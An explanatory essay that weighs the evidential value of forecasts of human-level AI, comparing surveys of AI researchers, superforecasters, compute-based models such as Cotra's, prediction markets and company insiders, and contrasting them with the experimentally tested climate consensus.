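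Researchers also read the same papers and react to the same new models. Their agreement may reflect accurate information, but they can all make the same mistake if that information is misleading. For instance, an impressive chatbot could make everybody overlook how much progress robotics still needs.

Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues describe these methods as independent and treat the shared shift as a strong signal. Elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. All three methods also respond to the same few product launches, so the shared shift is probably weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

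### Why this isn't like the consensus on climate change

People often compare agreement among AI researchers with agreement among climate scientists. A poll of climate scientists is useful mainly as a summary of tests that most people can't carry out themselves, and the case that greenhouse gases are warming the planet rests on those tests, not on the poll. Physicists measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, worked out what more of it should do to the atmosphere, and checked their predictions. For example, extra carbon dioxide should warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, while a brighter sun would warm both. Measurements show a warmer surface and a cooler stratosphere. Many groups using different instruments could have refuted the theory, but none did.

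Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have not been tested in this way. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to early climate projection. A single person or team usually builds each influential model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. They also suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence.

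Some narrower predictions about AI are much better supported. Language models' ability to predict text has improved in a regular pattern as companies have increased computing power and data by several orders of magnitude. Many past experiments therefore support the expectation that a larger model will predict text better. Concluding that it will also do every job better and more cheaply than people requires a further argument about how predicting text relates to doing jobs, and no experiment has settled that.

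When many people accept a forecast because of the same argument, their agreement adds little support for the forecast, because if the argument has a flaw, they have all missed it.

### Should we ignore the numbers?

Some critics say that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. On this view, publishing a figure as precise as the ESPAI's 2047 makes guesses look like measurements.

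AI Impacts accepts much of this. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and it would often rather people studied the issues more thoroughly than based decisions on the exact numbers. But it gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway.

People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. It also refutes the claim that no serious researcher expects HLMI within a few decades. Both claims are about what researchers believe, so the survey can refute them even if its respondents are poor forecasters. Refuting the second claim removes a reason for confidence that HLMI is far away, though it doesn't show that HLMI is near.

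AI Impacts' other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official making the decision.

This is a good reply to someone who would replace the survey with a hunch. It is less persuasive against someone who would rather prepare for a wide range of dates, which is roughly what Sarma and colleagues recommend. They compare AGI to a war or terrorist attack, for which governments make plans without first agreeing on how likely it is. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. (By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not accurate.)

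### Superforecasters, models and insiders

Other people prefer to rely on a different source altogether.

| Source | Main advantage | Incentives | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Know the methods | Reputation and funding within their field | No practice with distant dates |
| Superforecasters | Have a record of accuracy | Rewards for questions with early answers | May miss rapid technical change |
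| Trend and computing models | State their assumptions | Builders may favour results they expected | Sudden breaks, and unknown requirements |
| People inside AI companies | See unreleased systems | Investors, recruits and their own shares | May overrate how much AI helps them |

Superforecasters have practiced on many questions with clear results, as Kahneman and Klein recommend, but mostly over short periods. They have also underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts have. Sarma and colleagues say no evidence shows whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions look like other people's, without mentioning the spreadsheet error that Grace found in 2016. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about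 AI's risks after months of discussion.

Forecasting websites and prediction markets react faster than surveys. Metaculus users' median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though their definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Real-money markets have trouble forecasting distant dates, because few people want to tie up their savings for decades. If few people are trading, someone with a stake in an AI company could also move the price.

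Models have a good record against human judgement in other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared simple statistical rules with professionals. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases and also favours models over expert judgement.

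But Kahneman and Klein say that such a rule needs a set of similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. A hospital has thousands of earlier patients to base a rule on, but there are no past cases of human-level AI arriving. Researchers can fit a model of next year's benchmark scores to past scores, but a model that predicts HLMI depends on their assumptions about what HLMI requires.

The best-known computing model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, compares the computing power available for training AI with estimates based on the human brain. Its median date was around 2050, and some analyses using newer data give around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and Bostrom's 1998 estimate spanned a thousandfold range. A thousandfold error moves the date by about five years if the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, as it roughly has since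 2010, and by about twenty years if growth slows to a doubling every two years.

Insiders at AI companies know about systems and experiments that nobody else has seen, and company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. But a company that predicts AGI soon may find it easier to raise money and hire people. Its spending then looks like evidence that AGI is coming, although the spending partly reflects the company's own forecast and its fear of falling behind a competitor.

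Insiders may also misjudge what they see every day. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but the experiment shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update could have the same problem, because one of its methods extrapolated the speed-up that employees reported.

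### Different questions need different experts

Neuroscientists, physicists and theoretical computer scientists know the facts relevant to whether superintelligence is physically possible, and philosophers are useful for finding hidden assumptions. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued in 2008 that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala replied that a machine could still outperform every person in every situation a person would ever meet.

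Readers can check each step of the argument from the brain, and nobody needs a forecasting record to debate it. The argument has stood up well to criticism, which is the main reason to trust the claim that superintelligence is possible more than any predicted date. The nine yes answers at Asilomar add little to that case.

AI researchers have the most relevant knowledge about whether known methods are enough, because they work with those methods and see where the methods fail. The doubts about scaling in AAAI's 2025 survey therefore deserve attention. But researchers have experience only with existing systems, and recent systems have often surprised them.

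When superintelligence arrives depends on much more than AI research, including chip factories, electricity, investment and regulation. No profession covers all of these. Armstrong and Sotala expect chief executives, physicists and mathematicians to be no more accurate than anyone else about AI, however brilliant they are in their own fields. Outsiders can't check a predicted date the way they can check an argument, so they have to trust the person predicting it, and nobody has yet earned that trust for dates decades away.

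How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. People at AI companies can now measure some of this speedup and get results within months, so they could become real experts on it. But Sarma and colleagues note that the companies keep the most informative data to themselves.
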